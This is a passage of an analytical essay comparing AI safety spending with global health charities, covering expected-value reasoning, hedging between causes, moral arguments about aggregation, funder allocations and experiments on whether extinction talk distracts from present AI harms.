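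This depends heavily on assuming a bell curve, which makes extraordinary charities almost impossible. *Charity Cost-Effectiveness Really Does Follow a Power Law* tested cost-effectiveness data for global health interventions and found that two other distributions fitted well. Extreme values are much more common in both than in a bell curve, so very high estimates should be discounted less. However, the data cover only global health and can't show how good the best AI safety projects are.

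Mourrat has a different objection to maximising expected value. The usual justification is the law of large numbers, which says that over many independent gambles, good and bad luck mostly cancel, so the total ends up close to the sum of the expected values. But as far as he knows, we get only one universe in which to bet on the long-term future, so nothing averages out. Economists justify maximising expected value without relying on repetition, by showing that anyone whose preferences among gambles meet certain consistency conditions acts as if maximising the expected value of some scale of how good outcomes are. That scale can have a ceiling, which blocks fanaticism, but then once outcomes are close enough to the ceiling, no improvement is worth even a small extra risk.

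Someone who thinks AI has a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe can take the problem seriously without fanaticism, but may need fanaticism to claim that a project with a negligible effect on that chance does more good than saving 200,000 children.

### Two kinds of caution

People who dislike gambles can reach opposite conclusions, depending on what they want to avoid. Some want to avoid spending money that achieves nothing. On the middle estimate, $1 billion of safety spending has about a one in 25,000 chance of preventing everyone's death. That saves an expected 330,000 people alive today, compared with 200,000 if the money went to GiveWell's charities. One way to model this caution is to square the probability of success. The chance then counts as one in 625 million, and the safety spending is worth only about 13 lives.

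Squaring the probability makes much less difference on the total view. Safety work still does better than the charities if survival would make possible more than about 125 trillion lives, and Greaves and MacAskill assume 10^24. A donor would have to be much more cautious than this, or expect a much shorter future, for the total view to favour the charities.

Other people mainly want to avoid the worst outcomes for the world, whether or not their own money makes the difference. Extinction is one of those outcomes, so this kind of caution favours AI safety. Someone who considers extinction twice as bad as its death toll implies would value the same project at 660,000 lives.

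### Dividing the money

Mourrat worries that Clara ignores the downsides of changing her mind. He imagines the three characters running a charity, ABCPhil, which spends 0.1 percent of world GDP every year. For ten years it funds only existential interventions, then for ten years only growth, and so on. He suspects that dividing the money equally all along would do more good, and he expects our beliefs about the far future to keep changing, mostly at random.

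He calls the losses from such reversals switching costs, and he worries most about the human ones. Someone who wants to improve health in poor countries will find it depressing to be surrounded by people who think the work negligible, and will probably leave. If someone finds a great argument for growth ten years later, few people will remain who can act on it. The argument may never be found, because the people most likely to think of it will have left.

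Mourrat's alternative is a "hedging" rule. Clara gives money to Alice and Bob in proportion to how likely she thinks each is to be right, and lets them spend it as they think best. If she is equally confident in both, half goes to growth and half to reducing risk. Mourrat treats hedging and maximising expected value as reference points, and leaves Clara to judge how far to lean towards each. He doesn't claim that hedging is always better.

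A simple example suggests that switching costs justify some division of the budget, but less than a proportional one. Suppose a funder favours safety for ten years and then growth for ten. We judge each decade by the funder's beliefs at the time, and a year's budget spent on the less favoured option scores one point. If the funder puts everything into its favourite, it wastes three years rebuilding expertise after it switches. If it always keeps 10 percent in the less favoured option, we assume it loses no years.

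| Strategy | Score if the favourite is 10 times as good | Score if it is 1.5 times as good |
|---|---|---|
| Everything to the favourite | 170 | 25.5 |
| Half to each throughout | 110 | 25 |
| 90% to the favourite, 10% to the other | 182 | 29 |

Equal division ranks last in both columns, and the small stake ranks first. If a modest budget is enough to keep a field's experts together, a funder can protect itself against a change of mind without giving each view its full share. Equal division looks better if each extra dollar in a field does less good than the one before, but someone who maximises expected value would already take that into account.

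One commenter thought that this part of the post missed the real disagreement. Effective altruists who face questions they can't answer already tend to pursue several approaches at once, both across causes and within AI safety research. They disagree about whether growth interventions are plausible enough to include. The commenter added that people can think a colleague's project is unimportant and still be kind and supportive to the colleague. Mourrat agreed and said that a few disappointing personal experiences might have made him worry too much.

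Daniel was more sympathetic to the argument from switching costs. He thought it was a reason for some people working on the long-term future to pursue growth, and for others to check whether prioritizing existential risk is correct.

The hedging rule can't settle whether growth belongs in the portfolio. If a growth project advances the world by only nine hours, Alice will spend her half of the money on safety too. Growth belongs there only if someone finds a project that advances the whole world much more cheaply than Ord expects, or if supporting a few people to look for one is worth the cost.

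### Can causes differ by a factor of millions?

Another commenter directed Mourrat to two essays that question whether causes differ enormously in value, neither of which discusses growth. Brian Tomasik's *Why Charities Usually Don't Differ Astronomically in Expected Cost-Effectiveness* suggests that many charities differ by at most 10 to 100 times. He thinks a factor of 10^30 is almost impossible, because everything we do may affect the whole future a little, and it would take "razor-thin exactness" to keep those effects so small.

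His main argument is that every charity has several kinds of effect. Suppose charity A scores 1,000 on its main aim and charity B scores 1. If their scores on three indirect effects are 10, 40 and −20 for A, and 0.5, 6.5 and −1 for B, the totals are 1,030 and 7, so A is about 147 times better instead of 1,000 times. People also move between causes. If 5 percent of those who join a movement because of poverty later turn to AI safety, recruiting someone to fight poverty is about 5 percent as good for AI safety as recruiting someone to work on it directly. Many members of the effective altruism movement went from bednets to AI in this way. However, this is an argument for building a movement around poverty, not for buying more bednets, which does much less to recruit people.

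*Why Charities Might Differ in Effectiveness by Many Orders of Magnitude* (2014) replies that indirect effects may multiply the direct ones instead of adding to them. If every life saved leads on average to the same amount of further good, a charity that saves 1,000 times as many lives does 1,000 times as much good in total. This is convincing when comparing two bednet charities, whose indirect effects both come from healthier children, but less so when comparing bednets with AI safety, because they affect the future in different ways. Tomasik's additive model is probably closer to the truth in that case.

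Counting bednets' effect on health systems doesn't by itself close the gap. By Greaves and MacAskill's estimates, AI safety reduces extinction risk about 5,000 times as much per dollar as spending on health systems does. Even if bednets strengthened health systems as much as spending designed for that purpose, they would have to reduce extinction risk 50 times more per dollar to bring the ratio down to Tomasik's 100, or the AI estimate would have to be 50 times too high. An error that large isn't far-fetched, because the AI estimate is based on judgment.

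Tomasik also warned that returns look highest before large donors arrive. He guessed that work on controlling advanced AI had about $1 million a year in 2014, and predicted that money and attention would follow if the problem was real. Both have since followed, and Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that one nonprofit, Redwood Research, runs on a $36 million grant. But Tomasik recognised that early supporters may deserve credit for attracting the later money.

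Tobias Baumann makes a shorter argument in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Uncertainty smooths out differences in impact*. Suppose your best guess is that option A helps a billion beings and option B a thousand. If you give B even a 10 percent chance of also helping a billion, it helps about 100 million in expectation, and A is only ten times better. A is still only ten times better if it helps 10^50 beings and B has a 10 percent chance of matching it. Baumann thinks we are too confused about cosmology, consciousness and decision theory to easily rule out such chances.

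Applied to Bob, this would cut safety's advantage from 330 million-fold to about tenfold. But it requires a 10 percent chance that the growth intervention improves humanity's chances of survival as much as the safety intervention does. Faster growth might also bring dangerous technology sooner. If the growth intervention had a 10 percent chance of doing that much good and a 9 percent chance of doing as much harm, its expected benefit would be 1 percent of the safety intervention's, making safety 100 times better. Baumann accepts that good and harm can cancel in this way, and says this can leave a reliably good option many orders of magnitude ahead.

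He also accepts that a tenfold difference is still massive in practice. Both essays therefore give good reason to doubt that AI safety is virtually infinitely preferable, but they offer little support for the view that bednets are better.

### How large funders divide their money

Mourrat thought his hedging rule was roughly how Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, operated. The funder called its approach worldview diversification. It set money aside for several sets of values and assumptions, then looked for the best grants under each, instead of giving everything to the cause with the highest expected value.

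Coefficient Giving directed over $1 billion in 2025, its largest annual total and over 50 percent more than the year before (Berger 2026, *2025 Letter from the CEO*). Most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Forbes India's *Change agents* reports that the largest share of the couple's giving so far has gone to global health, although they have funded AI safety for a decade. Tuna supports AI safety because she thinks competition pushes companies to develop AI as fast as possible, while managing the risks requires coordination between companies and between countries.

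Global health has since received much more. Coefficient Giving had planned to give $175 million to GiveWell's recommendations in 2026, but in July it raised that to $1 billion. *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion* (Coefficient Giving 2026) described the increase as "a one-off surge rather than a new steady state". But Coefficient Giving then committed another $3.5 billion for 2027 and 2028 (Reid 2026, *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028*). This brought the three-year total to $4.5 billion, including $2 billion to expand GiveWell's malaria work. By comparison, GiveWell directed $427 million from all its donors in its 2025 accounting year (GiveWell 2026).

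Reid's reasons are practical and have little to do with how likely any view of the far future is to be right. Good Ventures wants to spend faster. Coefficient Giving expects other donors to arrive soon and take the cheapest opportunities, so it would rather save lives now, while doing so costs less. Charities also need time to hire staff and expand before they can use much larger sums.

Coefficient Giving is expanding its AI work at the same time, for a different reason. Its *Project Tailwind*, a call for people to found AI safety organisations, argues that the world isn't ready for transformative AI and that nobody is responsible for some of the critical problems. The portfolio also includes growth. *Coefficient Giving Launches $200 Million* mentions a $120 million Abundance and Growth Fund, and in 2026 the organisation published a model for estimating the social value of faster economic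 progress.

The success of AI companies may pay for both causes. Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI go public, though Stan notes that this is a projection, not a commitment. Coefficient Giving has also promised future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments to bednets, according to the Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026). But if AI safety relied on this money, much of the funding for independent scrutiny of AI companies would depend on those companies' share prices.

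A small donor doesn't have to divide their money in the same way. Someone giving $1,000 can give it all to the cause they think is most underfunded, because other donors already fund a variety of causes.

Careers are harder to divide than money. Mourrat notes that the 80,000 Hours advice he was questioning in 2019 recommended, especially to people who doubt that they can or should focus on long-term effects, work such as improving health in poor countries. Sorting people by their beliefs in this way is close to applying his hedging rule to a whole community, but it preserves expertise in both fields only if people who choose global health still feel welcome.

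## What do both ways of asking the question leave out?

Mourrat compared AI safety with fighting poverty, and Daniel compared reducing the risk that growth stops with making growth faster. Both took the better option to be the one that adds more value in expectation. Many moral philosophers would object, because they think people in severe need have a claim to help even when someone could produce more total value elsewhere. Ord's graph of value over time leaves out such claims, and he acknowledges that his framework doesn't cover parts of morality unrelated to value, such as personal freedoms or unbreakable rules.

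### Claims that don't depend on the total

Crary (2023), a philosopher critical of longtermism, writes that a "conspicuous subset" of effective altruists championed the movement's turn towards the far future. Hupfer, in *Bednets versus Rocket Ships*, argues that this change of priorities could wrong the people it leaves behind. In the figures she takes from Greaves and MacAskill, $100 saves 0.025 lives if spent on bednets and adds a trillion future lives, 40 trillion times as many, if spent on preventing an AI takeover. A donor who follows these figures once may harm nobody, but if donors follow them every time, money keeps moving away from people in need, particularly in low-income countries.

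Hupfer compares this to a law that never mentions a minority but gradually gives its neighbours resources the minority would have received. After ten years the minority is much worse off, and she thinks it is reasonable to say the law seriously harmed them. Longtermists typically answer that work for the far future can't do serious harm in the short term, but Hupfer thinks this answer fails. If causing serious harm is always wrong, then repeatedly putting the future first is wrong too. If high enough stakes can justify the harm, then tens of trillions of future lives will always justify it.

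Her analogy assumes that the minority had a claim to the money. Citizens have such a claim against their own state, but the two sides dispute whether a sick child has one against a donor in another country. The stakes are also not always as high as Hupfer suggests, because a donation may make only a small difference to a vast future. On Thorstad's assumption of a 20 percent risk of extinction every century, $1 billion of AI safety work would give humanity about two more days, or some 41 million years of life in total. The same money would save 200,000 children, who would gain about 12 million years between them. A duty to people in severe need could plausibly outweigh a benefit three or four times as large, but probably not one 40 trillion times as large.

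Someone who accepts such a duty could set aside a fixed share of their giving for people in severe need and give the rest wherever it does the most good. A strict longtermist has no reason to do this, since every dollar in the fixed share would do more good elsewhere.

### Can many tiny chances outweigh a few large ones?

Curran (2025), in *Longtermism and aggregation*, explains more precisely how a duty to help could still hold despite such enormous totals. In her first example, a driverless train is heading for an unconscious man. A bystander can stop it, but this will make all the passengers late. Most people think she must stop it however many passengers there are. Yet if enough small harms could always outweigh a large one, the bystander should let the man die when there are enough passengers.

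Curran then describes Arthur, a philanthropist who can pay for treatment that will almost certainly save ten dying patients. He could instead fund AI security research for a country of 100 million people, each of whom has a one in a million chance of dying in an AI catastrophe. The research would halve that chance, saving 50 people in expectation, so it is the better choice under a rule that counts only expected lives.

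On some moral theories, Arthur should instead compare people's claims one at a time. Each patient will certainly die without the treatment. If Arthur chooses the patients, each citizen loses at most a one in two million chance of survival. So on these theories he should choose the patients, however many citizens there are.

Less strict theories allow smaller claims to add up if they are serious enough compared with the claim on the other side. For example, saving ten people from quadriplegia might come before saving one person from death. To decide which claims are serious enough, Curran asks whether someone may refuse to bear the smaller burden to spare another person the larger one. Suppose Harry sees a child choking on the other side of a road with poor visibility. Crossing carries a very small risk that a car will kill him, but most people think he has to go. Curran argues that if a risk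 that small doesn't entitle Harry to refuse, such risks don't count against a near-certain death, even when 100 million people bear them.

A defender of the research might say Arthur should consider how many people will die, not how much each person's prospects change. Curran agrees that this would help the case for the research if the citizens' risks were independent, since Arthur could then expect about 50 more deaths without it. But an AI catastrophe kills everyone in the country or no one. There is a 99.99995 percent chance that the research saves nobody, so Arthur can't justify letting ten patients die by pointing to the 50 people he expects to save.

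Real poverty programmes are less like Arthur's treatment than the example suggests. In GiveWell's Nigerian example, malaria medicine lowers each child's risk of dying by about one in 400. On the middle estimate, $1 billion of AI safety work lowers everyone's risk by one in 25,000. The child's claim is about 65 times stronger, but the medicine doesn't save the child from certain death. On the high estimate, the two claims are nearly equal. A duty to accept a one in 25,000 risk of death to spare a child a one in 400 risk is much less obvious than Harry's duty to cross the road.

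Curran's point about independence applies to malaria. Children's deaths from it are largely independent of each other, so a charity that treats millions of children can be practically certain that the medicine will save some of them, while nobody can be that certain that AI safety work will save anyone.

Curran's argument also has consequences that many people would reject. She allows that theories that don't add up small claims may rule out ordinary measures against natural disasters, because these also give many people a slightly better chance of surviving an event that probably won't happen. She suggests that perhaps no moral theory can consistently require us to save the man on the track and also permit us to guard against catastrophes, and she doesn't insist that readers give up longtermism.

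Some critics think longtermism would be false even if people had promising ways to benefit vast numbers of future people. In *How to neglect the long term*, Wilkinson uses a series of impossibility results to show that this position has severe theoretical drawbacks, which he suspects are worse than those of accepting longtermism. His argument doesn't apply to critics such as Thorstad, who doubt that the available projects do so much good.

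Some positions fall in between. Floris (2026), for example, argues that people who will live in the distant future already have some rights, because we expect them to exist, but that their rights are less stringent than those of people alive now. On that view, we owe something to both groups, and we can't settle every conflict between them by counting future people.

### A future that lasts but goes badly

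The distant future also depends on more than growth and survival. Humanity could survive for a billion years under a cruel government, or with values that permit enormous suffering. Suppose a surviving humanity has a 70 percent chance of a future worth 100 units and a 30 percent chance of one worth −100. Survival is then worth 40 units on average. If the chance of surviving is 90 percent, raising it by one percentage point adds 0.4 units. Raising the chance that a surviving humanity has the good future from 70 to 71 percent adds 1.8 units, over four times as much. If the bad future were more likely than the good one, preventing extinction would make things worse on average.

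Beckstead calls lasting differences of this kind trajectory changes. Speeding up development makes things happen sooner, while a trajectory change alters what happens. If Thomas Edison had not invented the light bulb, someone else would soon have done so. But the particular group of men who wrote the US Constitution could easily have written a different one, and it has been hard to change ever since.

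Bostrom's argument about astronomical waste shows that preventing extinction is worth far more than modestly speeding up progress. Beckstead points out that it doesn't show that preventing extinction is worth more than other trajectory changes. Saving humanity is obviously better than making its future a millionth better, but the smaller problem may still be the better one to work on if it is more neglected or easier to make progress on.

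Beckstead thinks this makes broad approaches more attractive than many longtermists suppose. Better education, science and political systems might improve the future in ways nobody can predict in detail. He also counts helping the poor as a broad approach, so poverty programmes could matter in the long run even if they do little for growth. But he doesn't claim they are the best broad approach, and Daniel's doubt applies here too, since nobody chose these programmes to improve institutions or values.

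Bostrom replied that existential risk already covers many of these cases, because getting permanently stuck in a very bad state counts as an existential catastrophe. He also suggested that many sufficiently good civilisations would move towards the best possible future over time. If so, most futures end up either very good or very bad, and avoiding catastrophe is a reasonable summary of what matters. It isn't a reasonable summary if there are many stable futures in between, and nobody knows which is the case.

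Ord's formulas show how large a lasting improvement has to be. Besides enhancements, which improve every year by the same proportion, he considers gains, which add the same amount of value every year. If the fixed amount is g and humanity has T years left, then:

value of a fixed improvement = g × T

Ord's examples of fixed improvements include saving a species or a work of art, if such things have value in proportion to how long they last. Their value grows with the length of the future but not with how good it becomes. Suppose saving a species makes every year better by 1 percent of this year's value, and the average future year is a billion times as valuable as this one. Saving the species then adds one part in 100 billion to the future's value.

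An enhancement doesn't have this weakness, because it multiplies everything that comes later. On the middle estimate, $1 billion of AI safety work lowers a 10 percent risk by 0.004 percentage points, which makes the future about 0.0044 percent more valuable. A political reform that made every future year better by the same proportion would be just as good. If the reform had only a 1 percent chance of lasting, it would have to make each year 0.44 percent better. Even an improvement that small would have to last as long as humanity does, and it would have to be one that nobody would have made later.

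Most improvements fail that last test. Ord thinks the best candidates are changes made shortly before something, such as the values that guide humanity, becomes fixed for good. Advanced AI might make those values permanent if it let one government or company keep control indefinitely. Some AI safety work would then do good in both ways, since an AI system that escapes control and one that serves a dictator could each ruin the future without killing everyone. But research that only makes AI obey its owner might prevent AI from escaping control while making it more likely to serve a dictator.

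The same reasoning also leaves open a case for progress. Ord thinks advancing progress could be worth more in the long run than reducing existential risk only if it did something more complicated than make everything happen sooner. For example, it might speed up defensive technology or moral progress more than other kinds of progress. Daniel's question leaves out this possibility because it treats growth as a single quantity that can only be larger or smaller.

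### How AI could change the value of poverty programmes

If AI transforms the world economy within a couple of decades, it will change how much good a bednet or a cash transfer does. The comparison so far has left this out because it has treated AI as a danger and poverty as a separate problem.

Programmes that work by raising future earnings would lose the most value if AI transformed the economy. A ten-year-old treated for worms this year might start work at 18 and earn more for the next 40 years. If AI made human labour nearly worthless 15 years from now, the child would get only seven of those 40 years of higher earnings. The benefit would also be cut short if AI made everyone so rich that the extra wages hardly mattered. Cash transfers would lose much less of their value, because families spend the money within a few years.

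Programmes that save lives fall in between. Higher adult earnings make up well under half of the benefits GiveWell models for malaria medicine, so losing them all would leave most of the value. The rest depends on how long the children live. Suppose a child saved this year would normally live another 60 years, but there is a 10 percent chance that AI kills everyone in ten years. The child's expected gain falls only to 55 years. If survivors also have an even chance of living another 120 years instead of 60 thanks to AI, the expected gain rises to 82 years.

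On these assumptions, the prospect of advanced AI favors saving lives over raising future incomes, but it is little reason to stop fighting poverty. It could even be a reason to help sooner, since a child who dies this year will miss whatever AI makes possible.

All this depends on who gets the benefits. People still die of malaria, which shows that inventing a cheap treatment isn't enough to get it to those who need it. AI could help poor countries by providing medical advice or teaching where there are few doctors and teachers. It could also close off a route out of poverty. South Korea caught up with richer countries partly by selling them goods that its workers could make more cheaply, and a country can't do that if machines elsewhere make the goods for even less. The world could then become far richer while the poorest countries still needed bednets, and a donor who had stopped funding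 bednets because they expected AI to help would have made a serious mistake.

### What the next dollar or career adds

A ranking of causes is also a poor guide to what one more donor or worker achieves. The United States and several other rich countries have cut foreign aid since 2025, while budgets for AI safety have grown. Both changes make the next dollar for poverty look better than it did when Mourrat wrote. The aid cuts may leave cheap ways of saving lives unfunded, but they may also weaken the clinics and supply chains that charities depend on.

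Suppose the cuts leave enough gaps for charities to save a life for $2,500 instead of $5,000. On the present-people view, $1 billion of AI safety work would have to lower the risk of everyone dying by 0.0049 percentage points to match them, twice as much as before. The middle estimate is 0.004 points, so the charities would do more good. If growth in AI safety budgets had also halved what another dollar achieves there, the charities would do about two and a half times as much good per dollar.

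The same changes would make little difference to someone who takes the total view and expects a million safe years after this century. By that person's count, AI safety work adds about 27,000 times as many years of life per dollar as the charities do, on the middle estimate. Dividing that by four still leaves about 7,000. Changes at the margin can reverse a close ranking, but reversing this one would require the argument behind it to be wrong.

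Careers are also harder to compare because people differ in what they are good at and often take jobs that someone else would have filled. If a safety researcher would do 100 units of good in a post and the next-best applicant would do 95, hiring the researcher adds five units. If the same person could instead do 20 units of good running a malaria programme that would otherwise have no competent manager, that would be the better career, even though the safety post is five times as valuable. But if the safety post had 10,000 units at stake, being 5 percent better than the next applicant would be worth 500 units, and the safety career would be much better. The person would still have to be better than the next applicant, and in a field as competitive as AI safety many people won't be.

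A donor doesn't face quite the same problem, since accepting one donor doesn't mean turning away another. Someone could therefore believe AI safety is the more important cause, work on malaria because they are good at it, and give part of their salary to AI safety.

### Does talk of extinction crowd out other concerns?

Comparing causes can also affect how much people do for them. Mourrat feared comparing them would drive away people who want to fight poverty, and he thought people working on different causes help each other in ways that a comparison leaves out.

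Critics of AI safety have a related worry about public attention. *Big bang, low bar* reports that a 2023 editorial in the journal Nature urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". If attention is limited, warnings about extinction could draw it away from people whom AI is already harming, and perhaps from the world's poor as well.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the part of this worry that concerns AI. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, most in the United States and 1,500 in the United Kingdom. Some participants read five news headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing.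 Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes are in the next ten years, and how much they would matter.

The headlines about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They didn't reduce the corresponding ratings for present harms, which rose slightly in the first experiment. Participants in every group of the third experiment thought present harms were more likely than existential ones.

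One result did point towards distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance after the researchers adjusted for the number of hypotheses. The third experiment, which was larger, with 4,800 participants, found a rise of 0.11 points that could easily have been chance. The published figures imply a margin of error of about 0.3 points either way, so it is good evidence against an effect as large as the one in the second experiment.

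These experiments measured opinions shortly after people read a few headlines. They can't show what years of news coverage would do, or whether governments and donors move money even when public opinion stays the same. They also tested concern about AI's present harms, not about malaria or hunger. According to the University of Zurich, where both researchers work, Gilardi concluded that public debate "shouldn't be 'either-or.'" That conclusion is sensible for public opinion, but a donor with $1,000 still has to choose where to give it.

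Talk of extinction may also do less for AI safety than its supporters hope. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that such messages have not led to sustained public action, partly because people avoid thinking about death and find it hard to imagine exponential growth. They report that concern about AI rises when messages are about nearer harms, such as lost jobs, damaged relationships and poor mental health, a claim they tested on 1,063 people. If they are right, campaigners who want governments to regulate AI have a practical reason to talk about present harms as well.

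There is less evidence about money. Coefficient Giving has increased its support for global health and its work on AI at the same time, so the two don't have to compete when a funder's total spending is growing. But this is only one funder, and nobody knows how much it would have given to global health if it had never taken up AI.

None of this tests Mourrat's fear, which was about volunteers rather than the public. Reading five headlines for a survey is different from devoting a career to fighting malaria and then hearing colleagues call the work negligible. To find out whether such people leave, researchers would need to follow new members of effective altruism groups for several years and compare groups that rank the causes with groups that don't.
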